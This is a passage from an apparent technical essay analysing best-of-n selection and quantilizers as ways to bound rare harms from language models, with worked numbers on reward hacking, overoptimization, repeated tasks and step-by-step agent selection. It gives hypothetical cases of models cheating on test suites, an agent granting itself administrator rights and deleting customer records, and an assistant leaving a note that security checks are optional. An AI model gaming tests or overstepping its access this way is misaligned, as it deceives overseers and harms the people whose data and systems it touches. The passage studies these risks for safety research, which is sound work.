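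Drawing more samples makes cheating more likely on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 1% of attempts and cheats in 5%. If the test suite passes both, 6% of attempts pass, and five out of six of those are cheats. Best-of-50 finds a passing attempt 95% of the time and outputs a cheat 80% of the time, compared with 5% for a single attempt. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would see it rise from 6% to 95%, although the rate of honest solutions rises only from 1% to 16%.

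### Overoptimization

The harm bound concerns rare disasters, but a larger n can also reduce average output quality. In an early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and optimized against imperfect proxies for it. They measured optimization strength by KL divergence, which is about 1.4 nats for best-of-10 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. As KL divergence increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For the same KL divergence, best-of-n improved the gold score faster than reinforcement learning did, but also overoptimized faster. Larger language models gained less from optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount.

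*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of preference data (comparisons between outputs) used to train the proxy. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The paper's formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, both for best-of-n and for reweighting the base distribution by the score. This suggests that a developer who knows how much preference data went into a reward model can predict roughly at what point it will stop being useful.

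#### Why quality falls

Huang and colleagues explain the decline with the same inequality that limits harm. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on base samples, where the error is the gap between an output's score and its true quality. The inequality applies because squared error, like harm, is never negative. The mean squared error of best-of-n outputs is therefore at most n·ε², and their average error is at most √(n·ε²).

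The chance of missing a good output falls as n grows. Take a target policy that outputs only correct answers, and let C be its maximum ratio to β. If 1 sample in 100 is correct and the target chooses among correct answers in proportion to β, then C is 100. For quality between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n falls short of the target by at most a constant times

e^(−n/C) + √(n·ε²).

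If we ignore the constant, with C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.47 at n = 100, reaches its minimum of about 0.22 near n = 360, and exceeds 1 at n = 10,000, where it guarantees nothing. So the best n is again a few times 1/s. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the actual shortfall grows with √n, because the errors are on outputs so rare under β that only a large batch contains them.

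They conclude that a well-chosen n makes best-of-n nearly optimal when the target's maximum ratio is limited. Best-of-n can fall short when only the average ratio is limited, which happens when the target strongly favours a few outputs that β rarely produces. Its shortfall can then be proportional to ε^(2/3) even at the best n, while the best possible method achieves ε. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times larger.

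Their experiments show how much the outcome depends on the scorer. They drew 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small open language model, and selected among them with each of four reward models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, selecting with the smallest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with unselected answers, while selecting with the largest raised it by 13.1%. *From Curiosity to Caution (2026)* reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K with several reward models. These results are averages over questions, so selection can do harm on some questions even when the average improves.

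#### Separating n from the strength of selection

In best-of-n, a single number determines both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. Huang and colleagues propose a method, *InferenceTimePessimism*, that separates them. It draws n samples, sets a cutoff t, and gives each sample the weight

max(0, (score − t)/η),

where the developer chooses η and the method chooses t so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first one it accepts. This approximates the policy with a chi-squared penalty.

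The method is useful for the safety guarantee because η caps the maximum ratio. With scores between 0 and 1, t can't be lower than −η, so no weight exceeds 1 + 1/η. At η = 0.1, the method makes any output at most about 11 times likelier than it is under β, even if the developer draws 10,000 samples. Drawing more samples helps the method follow the chosen policy more accurately but doesn't strengthen the selection.

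On GSM8K with the smallest reward model, this method was 0.9% above unselected answers, within the margin of error, while best-of-8,192 was 5.6% below. With the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 was slightly better, at 13.1% against 12.4%, a difference also within the margin of error. The comparison somewhat favours this method, since Huang and colleagues reported its best η but fixed n for best-of-n. Tuning n might have avoided much of the loss.

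#### Finding the best n

Average quality can peak well before 100 samples, even with a scorer that is right about 99% of outputs. In an invented example, an output's true quality equals its score percentile, from 0 to 0.99, except that the top 1% of outputs are fakes with a quality of 0. The average quality is 0.49 for one sample and 0.81 for best-of-10, but it falls to 0.36 for best-of-100, which is worse than drawing one sample.

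*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *hacking threshold* for the number of samples, n, at which true quality peaks. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates this threshold.

1. Collect outputs with both a proxy score and a true score, which may come from a slower and better judge.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the base samples.
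3. Find the n at which the average true score under best-of-n stops rising, by solving ∫ r(u)(1 + n ln u)u^(n−1) du = 0, where r(u) is the average true score at percentile u.

For the scorer with fakes in the top 1%, the solution is about 9.5.

As n grows, the average true quality of best-of-n either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point, provided that true quality itself has at most one turning point as the percentile rises. That condition is probably common but needs checking. Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose quality is 1 for outputs between the 80th and 90th percentiles and for the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. The average quality of best-of-n then rises to 0.27 at n = 6, falls below 0.01 at n = 65 and rises to 0.63 at n = 10,000, so it has two turning points.

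The researchers tested the approach with 12,600 responses to each prompt and proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Where true quality rose and then fell as n grew, choosing the right n avoided the decline. If selecting by the proxy lowers true quality from the start, it is best to take one sample without any selection. In a separate test, the researchers reversed the proxy's ranking of the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n then achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, once they had tuned the weights in its random choice.

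They also propose drawing a random number of samples, 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and taking the best. When scores are uniform, this method's KL divergence from the base model is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. The maximum ratio of its output probabilities to the base model's is μ + 1, the average number of draws, so the harm bound is the same as for a fixed n equal to that average.

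Tuning n for quality does not limit rare harm. A calibration set of 10,000 outputs will usually contain no example of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 outputs, and one example would barely change the average. The hacking threshold can therefore be far above the largest n that a harm budget allows. It can also be far below that n if the scorer is poor.

#### When no sample is good enough

Best-of-n always returns something, even if every sample is bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that it selected more than twice as many unacceptable outputs at n = 32 as at n = 1. They argue that the problem is worst on hard prompts. If no sample is acceptable but the scorer wrongly approves 2% of them, the chance that it approves at least one is 2% with one draw and 48% with 32.

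A reward model trained on ordinary preference data learns which of two answers is better but not whether either is acceptable. Rho and Lee propose letting the people who compare answers reject every option. The reward model then learns a score that is above zero only for acceptable answers. Their procedure draws small batches, stops when a candidate clears a calibrated threshold, and can abstain if none does. In a test on writing positive film reviews, this cut unacceptable selections by 70% compared with best-of-n. A setting tuned for speed was 22% faster.

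Stopping early also lowers the limit on harm, because the maximum ratio is at most the expected number of draws. If a budget of 32 draws usually ends after 8, the limit is much closer to 8p than to 32p. Abstaining removes the pressure to use a bad output, but somebody then has to do the task another way.

### Whether a few bits of selection are worth having

Choosing one of n samples takes log₂ n bits of information, or 3.3 bits for n = 10, 6.6 for n = 100 and 10 for n = 1,000. One objection to quantilizers is that a q-quantilizer is little more than an optimizer limited to strategies describable in log₂(1/q) bits.

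In a numbered list of base samples, about one in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q, so an optimizer that can output a number of about log₂(1/q) bits can pick one out and do as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if the base gives a strategy that takes k bits to describe a probability of about 2^(−k), a quantilizer with q slightly below 2^(−k) does as well as an optimizer limited to k bits. Both results hold up to a constant number of extra bits. The critic concludes that quantilizers fail, because limiting an AI's output to a few bits already looked like an inadequate safeguard.

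For best-of-n, the first direction holds because a person who has the list of samples needs only the winner's number. But the equivalence covers only how well each agent achieves its goal, and the same number of bits can have very different consequences. With 6.6 bits, someone can pick one of 100 programs that β might write anyway, or one of 100 commands that each launch a powerful optimizer. If β almost never proposes such a command, best-of-100 almost never selects one. The second direction also depends on a base that includes every short program at its natural share. A language model may give some short programs much less probability than that, and the constant can be large enough to matter at n = 100.

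Jermyn objects in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that sampling provides few bits of optimization, since each extra bit doubles the number of draws. He also argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. In the worst case, this is right and even understates the danger, because the limit on harm grows faster than the score does. But it isn't true of every scorer. With 100 draws, a scorer whose ratings don't depend on harm can raise the success rate from 1% to 63% and leave the harm rate at p.

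The reply in the comments on his post was that quantilizers suit tasks that need little filtering. Tasks with a reliable check often need little, because correct programs are already common under β. If 1 sample in 100 passes, finding one takes about 6.6 bits of selection. Harm that occurs once in 100,000 samples has 16.6 bits of rarity, so 10 bits remain after selection, which is the earlier limit of 1 in 1,000. A task with a success rate of 1 in a million needs 20 bits, which is more than the harm's 16.6, so the guarantee no longer limits the harm.

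Jermyn's point about cost holds even on verifiable tasks. A model that succeeds 10% of the time needs a tenth as many draws as one that succeeds 1% of the time. If both have the same harm rate p, its p/s ratio is also a tenth as large. Spending on a better model may therefore improve safety more than spending on extra draws, but the model should be tested first because a more capable model can also have a higher p.

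Taylor suggested another way to get more out of a quantilizer, which she called *targeted impact*. As MIRI describes it, the designer requires low impact only within a specified domain. Jermyn could not follow the argument, because it seemed to lead to the same algorithm under the same condition. A possible explanation is that targeted impact changes only the harm function. The bound holds for any harm function, so a developer can count unwanted side effects as harm and leave out the intended effects, however large. For example, a proof that settles a famous problem could have a huge effect on mathematics without counting as harm. If this is right, targeted impact narrows what the guarantee covers and does not make selection any safer.

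### Choosing n from a harm budget

The bound turns into a rule once the developer decides how much harm is acceptable. If the output may be harmful with probability at most B, the rule is

n ≤ B/p.

With a risk budget B of 1 in 1,000 and a probability p of 1 in 100,000 that a sample is bad, n can be at most 100. If the developer's only evidence about p is m clean samples, p is below 3/m with 95% confidence, so n can be at most B·m/3. With the same B, 300,000 clean samples therefore also allow n = 100. If p is greater than B, even a single unselected sample exceeds the budget.

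OpenAI's count of misalignment flags on simulated coding tasks gives a harm rate of 0.13% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.063% for GPT-6 Astra. A 1% limit on harm, averaged over similar tasks, would allow n = 7 for Sol and n = 15 for Astra. In UK AISI's simulated security scenarios, Sol's rate was 6.3%, so even one sample would exceed the limit.

The task must also be easy enough that the model is likely to succeed within the permitted number of draws. Success usually takes about 1/s draws, where s is the success rate, so s has to be at least about p/B, which is 1% in the running example. If s were 0.1%, the 100 permitted draws would include a success only 9.5% of the time. The developer could then improve the prompt, use a model with a higher s or a lower p, or give the task to a person. Drawing another 900 samples would raise the general limit on harm to 1 in 100.

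If the scorer does not favor harmful samples, measuring harm among the selected samples can justify an n larger than B/p. If true quality peaks at a smaller n than the budget allows, the smaller n is better for both quality and safety. Samples drawn after a first batch has failed also count towards n.

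## Repeated selection across separate tasks

The rule n ≤ B/p covers a single choice, but a developer who uses best-of-n usually runs it on thousands of prompts. The guarantee then depends on whether the harms from different outputs add up or some harms arise only from several outputs together.

### Harms that add up

An *episode* is a separate task with its own prompt and nothing carried over from earlier tasks. Suppose a developer runs best-of-n on T episodes, and the total harm is the sum of the harms from the individual outputs. Selection multiplies the expected harm in each episode by at most n, so it also multiplies the expected total by at most n, however large T is. This holds even if one adversary scores every episode, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the harms are related.

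In the running example, 1 program in 100,000 has a security hole. Over 10,000 tasks, the average number of output programs with holes is 0.1 with one unselected sample per task and at most 10 with best-of-100. The chance that at least one program has a hole rises from 9.5% to as much as 99.995%.

Someone who needs one program may accept a 1 in 1,000 risk that it contains a security hole. A company that ships 10,000 programs at the same risk may end up with ten holes, and if a single hole lets an attacker into its network, the company needs to limit the total risk rather than the risk per program. For milder harms, such as an awkward translation, the benefits grow with use as fast as the harms do, so the same n may be fine at any scale. If a developer can accept only B expected harms in total, n must satisfy n ≤ B/(T·p). Allowing one expected hole over the 10,000 tasks gives n = 10. Over a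 million tasks, even unselected samples would contain ten expected holes, which exceeds that limit.

Popular services handle far more than that. Angell and colleagues describe a service with a million queries a day, each with at least a 1 in a million chance of a harmful output, which produces at least one harmful output a day on average. If the chance is exactly 1 in a million, best-of-100 could raise that average to up to 100 a day. Bringing the limit back to one a day would require a p of 1 in 100 million, and certifying that p would take 300 million samples with no harmful outputs.

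Whether selection can multiply the total harm by n depends on how the harm is spread over the prompts. If 1 prompt in 100,000 always produces a hole and the others never do, selection changes nothing, because every candidate for the bad prompt is already harmful. If every prompt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a hole, selection could multiply the total by the full n. Angell and colleagues found some evidence that harm is spread across many prompts when they gave language models 313 harmful requests. Repeated sampling eventually produced harmful answers to significantly more of the requests than a single sample would suggest, so for many prompts the harm rate was low but not zero.

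The worst prompts matter too, since the limit for each prompt is n times its own harm rate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) find that the highest rate among a set of queries grows predictably with the number of queries. They use this to forecast failures at up to a thousand times more queries than they tested. A developer could use such a forecast to estimate the n at which the limit becomes useless for the worst prompt a service is likely to receive.

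### Harms that need two outputs

Outputs that are each safe alone can cause harm in combination. Suppose one program saves text from users to a file without checking it, which is safe if people only read the file. A second program, written for another task, runs the contents of that file as commands, which is safe if only administrators write to it. Together they let any user run commands on the server.

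Suppose each of these features appears in 1 of 1,000 samples for its task. Without selection, the pair appears 1 time in a million. Now suppose each task uses best-of-16 with a scorer that gives higher scores to samples with these features, perhaps because they make the code shorter. On each task, at least one of the 16 candidates has the feature 1.59% of the time, and the scorer then picks it. Because the two tasks are separate, the pair appears 1.59% × 1.59% of the time, or about 250 times in a million. The table shows how often the pair appears per million pairs of tasks.

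| n for each task | Scorer favours neither feature | Scorer favours one | Scorer favours both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 252 |
| 100 | 1 | 95 | 9,065 |

Choosing among n samples makes any given output at most n times as likely, so any particular combination of outputs across T tasks becomes at most n^T times as likely. For 10,000 tasks at n = 100, that factor is 10^20,000, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

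The factor n^k overstates the danger of harms that need many rare parts, because such harms also start out rarer. If a harm takes k outputs and each part has probability r in a single sample, the harm's probability after selecting from n samples each time is at most (n·r)^k. Under best-of-16, a harm that needs three 1-in-1,000 features can rise from 1 in a billion to about 4 in a million. That is a 4,000-fold increase, but the harm is still much rarer than one that needs only two such features. The bound gives no protection once n·r reaches 1.

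The number of possible pairs is a bigger worry. In a company with 100 file-writers and 100 file-readers, any file-writer with the first feature can combine with any file-reader with the second. The chance that the company has at least one such pair is 0.9% without selection and 64% when the same scorer picks each program as the best of 16 samples.

### Taylor's repeated games

Taylor's warning about repeated games, in which an agent repeatedly makes the same kind of choice, comes from the same problem. For example, an agent might play two games, in each of which it names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution in each game is uniform.

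Suppose the player quantilizes each game separately with q = 1/8. It then names a number above 0.875 both times and scores 1.875 in total on average, compared with 1 for the base. But the base picks two numbers above 0.875 only 1 time in 64. If all the harm comes from such pairs, the expected harm is 64 times the base's, although each quantilizer alone can multiply expected harm by at most 8.

The other option is to quantilize the two games together, by ranking pairs of numbers by their total and picking at random from the top eighth. The player then gets a pair that adds up to at least 1.5, and scores 1.67 on average. No pair is more than 8 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the guarantee still holds, but the player loses some of the gain.

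Best-of-n can also select across all tasks at once, by drawing n complete sets of outputs, with one output per task, and keeping the set with the highest total score. Any set is then at most n times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. If scores are independent and normally distributed, best-of-100 on a single task gains 2.51 standard deviations. Choosing among 100 complete sets for T tasks gains 2.51/√T per task, which is 0.25 for 100 tasks and 0.025 for 10,000. The gain shrinks because good and bad luck average out within each set, so the sets have similar average scores. Over many tasks, selecting whole sets therefore hardly improves the outputs, while selecting separately for each task can lose the guarantee.

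Taylor avoids this problem by also assuming that the games are independent and that both the score and the harm are sums over the games. It is then safe to quantilize each game separately. The total harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's, by the same argument that gives the factor n for best-of-n.

The assumption that harms add up can fail badly. A thought experiment from early work on quantilizers involves a program that buys or sells one share every minute, where the base distribution does each half the time. Another computer records each choice as a 0 or a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as software. If the choices spell out the code of a dangerous AI, that AI starts running. No rule can make any single choice more than twice as likely as under the base, so under this assumption the trader would be at most twice as harmful as the base. Yet a trader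 that always spelled out the code would be 2^1,000,000 times as likely as the base to do so.

Separate quantilizers would almost certainly not cause this disaster, because there is no reason for a score based on trading profits to favour those particular choices. But Taylor's original bound was appealing because it required no trust in the scorer. When harms are not additive, safety depends on whether the scorer pushes many separate choices towards the same bad combination.

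Expected harm can still be bounded under a weaker assumption than additive harm. If the tasks are independent and the total harm is a sum of terms that each depend on at most k outputs, selection multiplies expected harm by at most n^k, however many tasks there are. For security holes that each involve two programs, the bound is n², or 256 at n = 16. It is hard to be confident about k, though, since k is a million in the trader example.

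### When tasks interact

Additive harm is a reasonable approximation for many uses of a language model. If a service translates letters for unrelated customers, a mistake in one letter seldom makes a mistake in another worse. The approximation is much less reasonable for programs that end up in the same company's systems. It can also fail in less obvious ways.

**Shared scorers.** Using the same scorer for every task is a problem when many copies of one flaw do more harm than the sum of their separate harms, for example because an attacker can write one piece of malware that works on all of them. If the harms simply add up, sharing a scorer does no damage. Suppose a flaw appears in 1 of 100 samples, a company generates 1,000 programs, and an attack becomes worthwhile once 50 of them have the flaw. Without selection, about ten programs have the flaw, and the chance of reaching 50 is below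 1 in 10^17. With best-of-16 and a scorer that gives flawed programs higher scores, about 149 have it, so an attack is practically certain to be worthwhile. If ten teams split the programs evenly and used different scorers, only one of which favored the flaw, about 24 programs would have it. Varying the scorers between tasks therefore gives some protection that the bound does not reflect.

Even when harms add up across tasks, an assistant's memory can make the tasks dependent. Suppose an assistant keeps notes that it reads in later tasks, and 1 sample in 1,000 writes a note that security checks are optional. With that note in its prompt, the assistant writes a program with a security hole 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000. Without selection, the next program has a hole about 2 times in 100,000. If the developer uses best-of-100 on both tasks, with a scorer that ranks the note and the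 hole highest, the chance rises to 6.1%, about 3,000 times higher. Selection on the first task makes the note 95 times more common, and selection on the second makes a hole more likely when the note is present. A tester who looked only at the first task would find nothing wrong, because the note does no harm by itself.

The same thing happens without a memory feature when later prompts quote earlier outputs. A developer may paste last week's program into a request for a new one, or a support assistant may look up its own past answers. The proof still works for the later task, but p must be the harm rate on prompts that contain *selected* outputs. A developer can measure this rate by saving the prompts the system receives after selection has been running for a while, drawing a single sample for each and checking those samples for harm. Tests on fresh prompts would miss the effect. Selection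 inside one response or agent run is the extreme case, since every choice becomes part of the prompt for the next.

A developer who knows that certain outputs will work together can treat them as one output. For the file-writer and the file-reader, the developer would generate 16 pairs of programs and pick the best pair, which limits the probability of the harmful pair to 16 in a million instead of 256 in a million. The average gain in score falls from 1.77 standard deviations per program to 1.25. This is a good trade for two programs but a poor one for a thousand, because the gain per program is divided by the square root of the number of programs grouped together.

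### Retraining on selected outputs

Developers can also repeat selection by training a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs and then selecting from the new model. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round makes the model only as good as best-of-n from the original, so further improvement takes more rounds. *BOND* (2024), which introduced a method of this kind, points out that best-of-n from a best-of-n distribution is the same as best-of-n² from the original, so k rounds amount to best-of-n^k. Each round uses the previous round's model as its base distribution, so a developer who compares each model only with the one before it sees a maximum ratio of 2 per round for best-of-2, but after ten rounds the ratio to the original model can reach 1,024. In the running example, the limit on programs with security holes rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in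 100. KL divergence is a poor warning sign, because under exact imitation it grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds while the maximum ratio grows exponentially. *BOND* reports that KL divergence rose linearly when Google's Gemma 7B was trained with a version of the method that updates the base gradually, and presents this as an advantage. Even n^k is a limit only if the training imitates selection exactly. The forum post *when to use quantilization* warns that schemes which alternate between imitating and optimizing can settle on one fixed action, and the possible harm then has no limit.

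## Selection at each step of one response or agent run

Selection can also repeat inside a single response. A model can write 16 versions of the opening, keep the best, write 16 continuations of it, and so on to the end, instead of writing 16 complete answers and keeping the best. This tends to reach higher scores with the same amount of generated text. But each choice can multiply the maximum ratio by n, and a harm rate measured on whole responses gives little information about harm at a particular step.

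### Choosing block by block

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) calls its version blockwise best-of-K, with K in place of n.

1. Sample n continuations of the text so far from the base model, each M tokens long.
2. Score each one with a *prefix scorer*, a network trained to predict the reward that the finished response would get if the base model wrote the rest without selection.
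3. Keep the continuation with the highest score and discard the others.
4. Repeat from the extended text until the chosen block ends the response.

If a block is the whole response, this is ordinary best-of-n. For an agent, a block can be one action, such as a command. If a scorer judges commands before they run, the agent can consider n commands and execute only one, so the rejected commands do no harm.

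Blockwise selection can match or beat best-of-n on whole responses with fewer samples. In a test that rewarded long replies, Mudgal and colleagues found that blockwise selection with 6 candidates matched best-of-50 on whole responses in both length and KL divergence. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar comparison on 1,024 prompts, with responses of up to 256 tokens. Choosing among 4 candidates every 16 tokens earned a higher worst-case reward than best-of-16 on whole responses, while generating a quarter as much text.

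Suppose a response's score is the sum of the scores of its ten blocks, which are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Blockwise selection has an advantage because it can keep the good blocks and drop the bad ones, while selection among whole responses has to take them together.

| Rule for a ten-block response | Text generated, in full responses | Average gain in score, in standard deviations | Maximum ratio |
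|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 on the whole response | 16 | 1.77 | 16 |
| Best-of-16 on one block | 2.5 | 0.56 | 16 |
| Best-of-2 on four blocks | 1.4 | 0.71 | 16 |
| Best-of-2 on every block | 2 | 1.78 | 1,024 |
| Best-of-16 on every block | 16 | 5.58 | 1.1 trillion |

In this model, best-of-2 on every block gains as much as best-of-16 on the whole response while generating an eighth as much text. A developer choosing among whole responses would need to draw about 50 million of them to match best-of-16 on every block.

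In practice the gain is smaller, because it's hard to score an unfinished response. Mudgal and colleagues found that their prefix scorer agreed with people about which of two replies was better 63% of the time on test data, compared with 71% for the ordinary reward model. When they selected for helpful and harmless replies, blockwise selection beat several reinforcement learning methods but did not match best-of-n on whole responses at the same KL divergence. Smaller blocks generally made the trade-off between reply quality and KL divergence worse.

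### A factor of n for every block

The last column of the table follows from the proof for best-of-n. At each block, the candidates are n independent samples given the text so far, so

Q(block | text so far) ≤ n × β(block | text so far).

The probability of a whole response is the product of these probabilities. Multiplying over B blocks gives

Q(a) ≤ n^B × β(a).

Choosing the best of 16 candidates for each of ten blocks requires generating as much text as best-of-16 on whole responses, but it allows a ratio of 16^10, or about 1.1 trillion, instead of 16. In the comparison on 1,024 prompts, a full-length response has 16 blocks, so choosing among 4 candidates for each block allows a ratio of about 4.3 billion. UK AISI let models take up to 200 turns in its simulated attack scenarios, and best-of-2 at every turn of a 200-turn run would allow a ratio of about 10^60, which would make the bound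 useless.

As with repeated retraining, KL divergence reflects little of this increase. Mudgal and colleagues calculate an upper limit on KL divergence by multiplying the usual limit for best-of-n by the number of blocks. They focus on values below 10 nats, because policies beyond that show significant signs of overfitting. Five blocks at n = 16 give a limit of 9.2 nats, but the maximum ratio is about a million. Their 6-candidate rule can match the KL divergence of best-of-50 only if replies average about three blocks. For a three-block reply, its maximum ratio is 216, compared with 50 for best-of-50.

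Selection can multiply the probability of a harm by the full n^B only if the harm requires an unlikely choice at every block. Suppose every block has the same small chance r of containing a security hole, whatever came before. Ten blocks then contain a hole with probability about 10r, and selection can raise this to about 10nr, an increase of only a factor of n. A harm that needs k unlikely blocks can become n^k times as common, just as harms that need several tasks can.

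#### Growing a tree

Some methods continue several partial responses instead of one. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts with 128 openings, each a quarter of the maximum length. It keeps the best 32, generates four continuations of each, and repeats until the responses are complete, when a reward model picks the best one. This generates as much text in total as best-of-128. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred TreeBoN's responses to those from best-of-128 in around 60% to 65% of comparisons. With only 8 openings and 6.3% of the computation, TreeBoN still won 55% of the time.

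The chance that a particular response's first block is among the 128 openings is at most 128 times that block's probability. Each later stage multiplies the limit by four, so the ratio is at most 128 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 8,192. That is far below the 268 million allowed by blockwise best-of-128 with four blocks, but still 64 times the limit for best-of-128 on whole responses. With 8 openings, the limit falls to 512. This version uses a sixteenth of the computation of best-of-128 on whole responses, but its limit on harm is four times as high.

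### Harm after a rare prefix

The factor n^B applies to the probabilities of whole responses. The simpler limit of n times p at each step, with p measured on unselected runs, does not hold in general, because a base that is safe on average may be unsafe after an unusual beginning.

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a server. In 1 run out of 10,000, it starts by giving itself administrator rights. In those runs, it deletes customer records 10% of the time, and it can't delete them without the rights. So without selection, the agent deletes records in 1 run out of 100,000.

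Best-of-16 on whole runs, compared on copies of the server, deletes the records at most 0.016% of the time. Suppose the agent instead selects the best of 16 at each of the two steps, with a scorer that always prefers administrator rights and deletion. At least one of the 16 first steps takes the rights 0.16% of the time. Once the agent has them, at least one of the 16 second steps deletes the records 81% of the time. The agent therefore deletes the records in about 0.13% of runs, which is 130 times the base rate.

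| n | Best-of-n on whole runs, at most | Selection at both steps, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 0.004% | 0.014% |
| 16 | 0.016% | 0.13% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The 0.13% rate applies only if the scorer gives the harmful option a higher score at both steps. If it scores administrator rights higher but deletion the same as the alternative, the rate is 0.016%. In the reverse case, it is 0.008%. A scorer that measures free disk space could well favour both, since administrator rights remove obstacles and deleting records frees space.

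Ordinary testing would miss the danger at the second step. In 100,000 unselected runs, only about ten reach that step, and about one of these deletes anything. As with an assistant that reads its own notes, a developer has to measure the harm rate on the prefixes that selection produces. The chance of harm in a whole run is at most n times the sum of the harm rates measured this way at each step. Here the second step's rate is 0.016% and the first step does no harm itself, so the chance of harm is at most 0.26%, about twice the true worst case. In a long run, the developer has to test every step this way. Cohen and colleagues' argument about unprecedented events also implies that rare prefixes are where a model is least likely to behave like the people it imitates.

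Published results on blockwise selection can't show how close real scorers come to the worst case. Mudgal and colleagues measured reward, win rate and KL divergence, and combined helpfulness and harmlessness in a single score. Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy on maths problems and GPT-4's preferences, using 100 prompts from each dataset. A test of that size would almost never contain a harm that occurs once in 100,000 runs. The proof allows a ratio of a trillion, but real harm could be much closer to the base rate.

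### Limiting the states an agent visits

The example suggests limiting how often an agent ends up with deleted records, rather than how much more likely each action becomes. An extension of quantilizers to *Markov decision processes* does this. These processes model an agent acting over time, where the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state.

The extension assumes that the hidden harm is a penalty P(s), zero or greater, for each state s the agent visits. Let Z(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in s, with later steps counting for less, and let Z₀(s) be the share for a trusted policy. Then

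Σ Z(s)P(s) ≤ (largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s)) × Σ Z₀(s)P(s).

This is Taylor's proof with states in place of actions. As before, all of the harm might be in the place with the largest ratio, so the extension looks for the policy with the highest value of

expected reward − η × (largest ratio of any state),

where η is the average penalty under the trusted policy. In the server example, a limit of 16 on this ratio keeps the probability of deleted records at or below 0.016%, however many steps the agent takes to get there.

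This can leave the agent much freer than a limit on whole runs would. Suppose it must carry out several harmless commands, the trusted policy chooses among 1,000 orders at random, and every order ends in the same state. An agent that always uses the fastest order makes that run 1,000 times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. If the states along the way are equally common under the trusted policy, or carry no penalty, the agent's choice does no extra harm.

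A limit on single actions gives no such protection. *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy in small updates, each of which keeps the probability of every action between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times its old value. This bound is meant to make training stable, not to limit hidden harm. With ε = 0.2, a single update can still make a sequence of 100 actions 1.2^100, or about 83 million, times as likely. The objective for each update also averages over the states the old policy visited, although the new policy may visit different ones.

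The best policy under the state limit is also practical to compute when the process is small. If rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step, some best policy depends only on the current state, and linear programming finds it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random. But the computation needs a list of all the states, the probability of every transition, and how often the trusted policy visits each state.

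A language model has far too many states for this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible texts of ten tokens. If the state is the full text so far, only one sequence of choices leads to it, so its ratio equals the ratio of that whole sequence, and the limit is as strict as a limit on whole responses. To gain anything, a designer has to treat many histories as the same state. Any difference this ignores, such as a note left in a file for a later run, must then have no effect on harm.

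A simpler design quantilizes over states directly. The agent visits every state once, records the rewards it observes, and settles in a random state among those with high rewards. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, 10% of states have an observed reward of at least 0.9, and 1% of all states have a high observed reward but a true reward of 0. If the agent picks from the 10%, at most one in ten of its options is worthless, so its true reward averages at least 0.81. A maximizer might settle in one of the worthless states. This design is unsuitable wherever a mistake is permanent, because the agent must be able to leave every state it visits.

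### Ways to keep a usable limit

#### Selecting whole runs

The simplest way to bring the maximum ratio back to n, however many steps each run has, is to draw n complete runs in a simulator, choose one, and carry out its actions in the real world. This requires generating no more text than best-of-n at every step, but it gains less. In the ten-block table, the gain at n = 16 is 1.77 standard deviations, compared with 5.58 for best-of-n at every step.

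The limit applies to harm in the simulator. If the real server responds differently from its copy, the chosen actions may no longer make sense. The model may also behave differently if it notices that it is in a simulation, as GPT-6 Astra often did in UK AISI's tests.

Comparing whole runs is rarely possible outside a simulator, because all n runs have to finish before the scorer can choose one, and the developer has to restore the original state after each. The developer can't unsend an email or recover deleted records without a backup, so discarded runs can do harm too. Choosing each action before executing it avoids this, but brings back the repeated choices that weaken the guarantee.

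For text and simulated runs, a developer can save computation by abandoning weak candidates early. Qiu and colleagues compare their tree with such a method, Speculative Best-of-N, which starts N responses and continues only the promising ones. Each promising response gets a single continuation, so the final response is still one of N independent samples and the maximum ratio stays at N. Writing several continuations of the same opening raises the ratio.

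Early rejection can lower quality, however. Qiu and colleagues found that reward models, which usually learn from complete responses, often gave erratic scores to partial ones. Scores for the first third of longer responses had little correlation with the final scores. Rejecting on such scores may discard the best candidate, but it cannot raise harm above N times p.

#### One budget for the whole run

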